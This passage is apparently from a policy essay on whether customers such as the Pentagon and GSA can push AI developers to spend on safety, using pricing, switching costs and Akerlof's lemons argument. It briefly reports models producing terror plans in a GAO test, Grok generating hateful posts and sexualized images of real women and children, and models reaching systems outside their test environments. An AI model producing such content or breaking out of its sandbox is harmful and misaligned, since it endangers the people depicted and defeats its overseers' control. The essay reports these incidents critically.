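But Anthropic was much smaller when it signed. In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue was $1.4 billion, and the contract could have provided up to $25 million of that, or 1.8 percent. A year later the same $25 million would have been 0.15 percent of quarterly revenue. A customer of a fast-growing developer loses bargaining power each quarter unless its spending grows as fast as the developer's revenue, so it has the most influence when it first signs.

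Anthropic, too, had more at stake with its other customers than with the Pentagon. Suppose half of its revenue from each customer was profit and a change the Pentagon wanted would cost $50 million. If only the $200 million contract was at stake, the change would be worth making only if it lowered the chance of losing the contract by at least 50 percentage points. If customers who provided 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue would also leave for a year, the company would lose another $340 million in profit, and a reduction of about 11 points would be enough. That helps explain why Anthropic fought the supply chain label, which could frighten other customers, much harder than it fought for the contract.

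The customer in this dispute wanted fewer restrictions, which makes *C*, the cost of giving in, harder to estimate because it would have included the loss of any customers and employees who left in protest. A developer known for caution may lose more business by dropping a safeguard than by keeping it, but only if enough of its other customers care.

### How easily companies change models

A company's software usually uses an AI model over the internet, sending text to the developer's computers and receiving text back. For a simple task such as summarizing letters, a programmer may need only a day to switch the software to another developer's model. The company must still check the new model's answers, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

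Agents are harder to move to another model. An agent that handles refunds may rely on many pages of instructions written for one model and on permissions to use several of the company's systems. A new model might misread an instruction that the old one followed, so staff have to test the whole process again.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one developer's models, 40 percent of it on 30 simple tasks and the rest on ten agents. Each simple task costs $2,000 to move elsewhere, and each agent costs $50,000. The company could move all the simple tasks for $60,000, and the developer would lose $400,000 a year in revenue. Moving the agents would cost the company $500,000, and the developer would lose the other $600,000. The developer should therefore believe a threat to move the simple tasks but doubt a threat to move everything.

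Many companies pay more than one developer. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology executives for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. But the executives said that switching was becoming harder as their companies built agents. Some companies choose different models for different jobs, so a company that uses five models may not be able to replace one with another.

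Companies rarely switch developers completely. Menlo Ventures, another investor, surveyed about 150 people who build with AI for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11 percent had changed developers in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer. Respondents chose models mainly for performance. Menlo had invested in Anthropic, which came first in its survey, but this gives it no obvious reason to understate switching. Both surveys are from mid-2025, and agents have become much more common since then, which has probably made leaving harder.

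Menlo's figure can be used to estimate how much a safeguard could be worth to a developer. Suppose 11 percent of a developer's business leaves each year, and a tenth of those departures are over safety. A customer that brings in $2 million of profit then has a 1.1 percent chance of leaving over safety, so preventing that loss is worth $22,000, which is less than most safeguards cost. But if the developer makes $5 billion a year from all its business customers, a safeguard that kept everyone who would have left over safety would be worth $55 million. Customers who are individually unimportant to a developer can therefore still influence it, provided they object to the same thing.

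### Why buyers who can't judge quality get less of it

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained what happens when buyers can't judge quality. His main example was used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good, but buyers see only that a car is for sale.

Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. Everyone could gain by trading. But if the price is $10,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers would be foolish to pay $10,000. At $6,000, the cars on offer are worth only $4,500 on average to buyers. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth at most three-quarters of it on average to buyers, so they don't buy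 any.

In Akerlof's used-car market, each car's quality is fixed, whereas an AI developer decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose a safer model would be worth an extra $10,000 a year to each customer and would cost the developer an extra $6,000 a year per customer. Both sides could gain if the customer could check that the model was safer. But if the customer thinks only half of the developers who claim to have a safer model are telling the truth, it will pay at most $5,000 extra. A developer that did the safety work would then lose at least $1,000 a year on each customer, which gives it a reason to cut its safety spending. If customers learn that developers are cutting back, they will trust safety claims even less.

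Customers learn more about a model's common failures from using it than about its rare ones. A company that processes 12,000 claims a year will see about 12 serious mistakes from a model that makes one per thousand claims, but only about one from a model that makes one per ten thousand, so it can probably tell the two apart within a year. If the rates are one in a million and one in ten million, it will almost certainly see no mistakes from either. Buyers can therefore reward developers for preventing common failures much more reliably than for preventing rare disasters.

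Microsoft's customers couldn't inspect its code in 2001 either, but they could roughly judge its security from the patches Microsoft released and the hours their staff spent on repairs. A company using an AI model has no comparable way to judge how readily the model would help someone plan an attack.

Outside tests can give a customer a reason to leave a supplier, but they may not identify a better one. FedScoop reported that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced viable terror plans in a GAO test. A buyer who learned this might be less willing to use any of them, but would have no reason to switch from one to another unless the test also showed which model was hardest to misuse.

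Akerlof's argument doesn't fully describe the AI market. It predicts that careful developers will struggle, yet Anthropic, which ranked first in the AI Safety Index, increased its revenue twelvefold in a year. Its customers may have bought Claude mainly for its capabilities, though. Developers also invest in safety because they fear lawsuits, new laws or a catastrophe. The argument is more convincing for safety work that nobody outside the company can see.

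Akerlof also described ways around the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. A guarantee works because it costs a bad supplier more than a good one, but AI developers' standard contracts don't guarantee accurate answers. A brand gives a developer something to lose if a failure becomes public. Independent audits could work somewhat like licenses if customers can trust the auditor.

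Auditors can have the same problem. An auditor who spends 1,000 hours testing a model has to charge more than one who spends 100, and a customer who sees only the final certificate may not notice the difference. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that a credible market for audits has to protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Otherwise developers could hire the cheaper auditor, and customers would learn nothing from the certificate.

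### What leverage remains at a dollar

In August 2025 GSA began signing AI developers to OneGov, its program for negotiating discounts for the whole government. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that GSA added OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in quick succession shortly before FedRAMP began giving chatbots priority. OpenAI charged $1 per agency, Google 47 cents per agency and Anthropic $1 per user.

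If an agency had canceled a $1 deal, OpenAI would have lost $1 in revenue. It might even have saved money, since answering questions from the agency's employees takes expensive computers. Current revenue alone would not have justified any safety measure to keep such a customer.

Developers presumably accepted these prices because they expected agencies to pay more later. Suppose an agency would spend $2 million a year at normal prices, and half of that would be profit. The developer could make $5 million over five years. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the agency will become a paying customer, its expected profit is $3 million. A $1 million safeguard would have to raise that chance to 80 percent to pay for itself. The customer's bargaining power therefore depended on future sales, which the developer could hope to win in other ways.

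The federal government as a whole was a far more valuable customer. GSA says that OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The estimate probably compares what agencies paid with normal prices. If so, it overstates what they would have spent, because they would not have bought a chatbot for many of those employees at $400 each. Even so, a developer had good reason to want to stay in the program.

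GSA could use that interest when the cheap deals ended. OpenAI's new agreement took effect in October 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Agencies pay half the normal price for the text that models process, with no platform fee and no minimum spend. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, protect GSA's right to the best available prices, and take part in a progress review after one year. The agreement includes GSA's AI terms on protecting government data.

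GSA therefore still had leverage, but it seems to have used it mostly on price. None of the terms GSA listed requires OpenAI to run a new safety test or set a minimum level of safeguards. GSA might be able to ask for these at the one-year review, although the review's stated purpose is to assess progress under the agreement.

Anthropic followed with a similar deal. Its $1 offer was extended by a month, and GSA then announced a 40 percent discount on usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google kept its price of 47 cents per agency and extended the offer until February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

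The new terms make it easier for agencies to leave than the Air Force's six-year commitment to Microsoft did. An agency with no minimum order can send half its work to another developer tomorrow without breaking a contract, and the first developer would immediately lose revenue. Agencies can also compare what other developers charge with Google's 47-cent offer.

But an agency may come to depend on a product before paying a normal price for it. OpenAI said that more than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under existing agreements. Wilkinson writes that agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing." Some agencies may not be looking for alternatives. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, gave Anthropic a sole-source award, which is made without competition between suppliers.

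Dudley sees Microsoft's "free" security upgrades of the early 2020s as a warning about the cheap AI deals, because agencies may struggle to refuse the later bills. Blake (2026), in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*, summarizes McKinsey's forecast that agencies will move to commercial prices through 2027. According to McKinsey, AI agents use five to 30 times as much text per task as simple chatbot questions. An agency that halves its price per unit of text but uses ten times as much text will pay five times as much as before. Gartner has also warned that charging by usage makes costs hard to predict. An agency worried about its budget will probably use its bargaining power to lower costs before it presses for safety.

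### Did Grok's failures cost xAI federal sales?

Elon Musk's company xAI provides a test of how customers respond to a safety failure they can see. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler." Millions of people could read the posts, so the problem was visible without an audit. The company apologized and blamed a change in the system's instructions.

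Six days later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials must have negotiated the contract beforehand, so the announcement isn't strong evidence that they ignored the posts. But they could have delayed it or said what xAI would have to fix, and they did neither publicly.

GSA reacted more cautiously at first. Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency had planned to include xAI in its new AI deals but dropped it after the Hitler posts, and that the White House later told GSA to bring it back. On September 25, GSA announced that agencies could each use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. The posts therefore seem to have delayed xAI's deal by about seven weeks compared with OpenAI's, which came in early August.

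A second failure followed that winter, when users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images, and it complied on a large scale. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in several other countries opened investigations. On January 12, 2026, during the scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would soon be available on the Pentagon's networks. Within weeks, xAI had reportedly agreed to supply models for classified systems as well.

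There is no public record of a federal agency canceling a Grok contract over either failure. Federal buyers had other suppliers, could see what had gone wrong, and at 42 cents had paid too little to be tied to xAI. The most important missing condition was probably harm to the customer. The people in the images were not parties to any federal contract, and an official using Grok to summarize a report had no direct reason to fear the same harm.

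Several facts weaken this conclusion. The government's version of Grok was separate from the one on X, so an agency could reasonably think that some of the failures on X wouldn't occur in its version. Musk was an unusually well-connected supplier, and if the White House did intervene, GSA's first decision is better evidence than its second of how an ordinary buyer would behave. The contract makes Grok available for 42 cents but doesn't show that anyone uses it, so some agencies may have quietly chosen other chatbots.

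Still, xAI gained federal business in the months after each failure. This gave competitors no evidence that federal buyers would reward them for spending more to prevent harmful images.

### Auditors without a purchase

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and agreed that outside auditors should check their safety controls. No customer is known to have obtained that commitment from them through a contract.

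Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor whether its models behave as intended and what they can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats, and should make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

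The accord covers much of what security certificates and FedRAMP leave out, since its auditors are supposed to examine the controls on the model's own behavior. It also avoids a basic limit of purchasing rules, because it applies to signatories even if they sell little to the government.

In the available accounts, purchasing power plays little part in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The accord also mentioned possible future laws or regulations, which gave companies a reason to show they could govern themselves.

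The idea for the pledge seems to have come from a supplier. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he pitched it at the dinner and reportedly wrote the draft.

Stan adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Both sell a great deal of technology to federal agencies, so they should have been among the first to sign if the government had made its business depend on signing. Nothing suggests that either lost a contract for not signing.

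The government's purchasing power may still have influenced the companies indirectly. A company that hopes to sell to agencies for years has a reason to please the president, and the signatories had seen the government exclude Anthropic seven months earlier. But the president can also affect them through regulation, lawsuits and export rules. Without an account from inside the negotiations, it isn't possible to separate his influence as a customer from these other kinds of influence.

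The commitments are also voluntary and create no legal requirement, though President Trump called them "morally binding." In December the White House set dates for carrying them out, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

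The White House did not announce a penalty for missing these dates. An agency could refuse to buy from a company without an auditor, but it would need to write that requirement into its own contract. Customers would also need to see what the auditors found. The accord sends the reports to the company's board, and if they stay there, a buyer comparing two developers will know only that both have hired an auditor.
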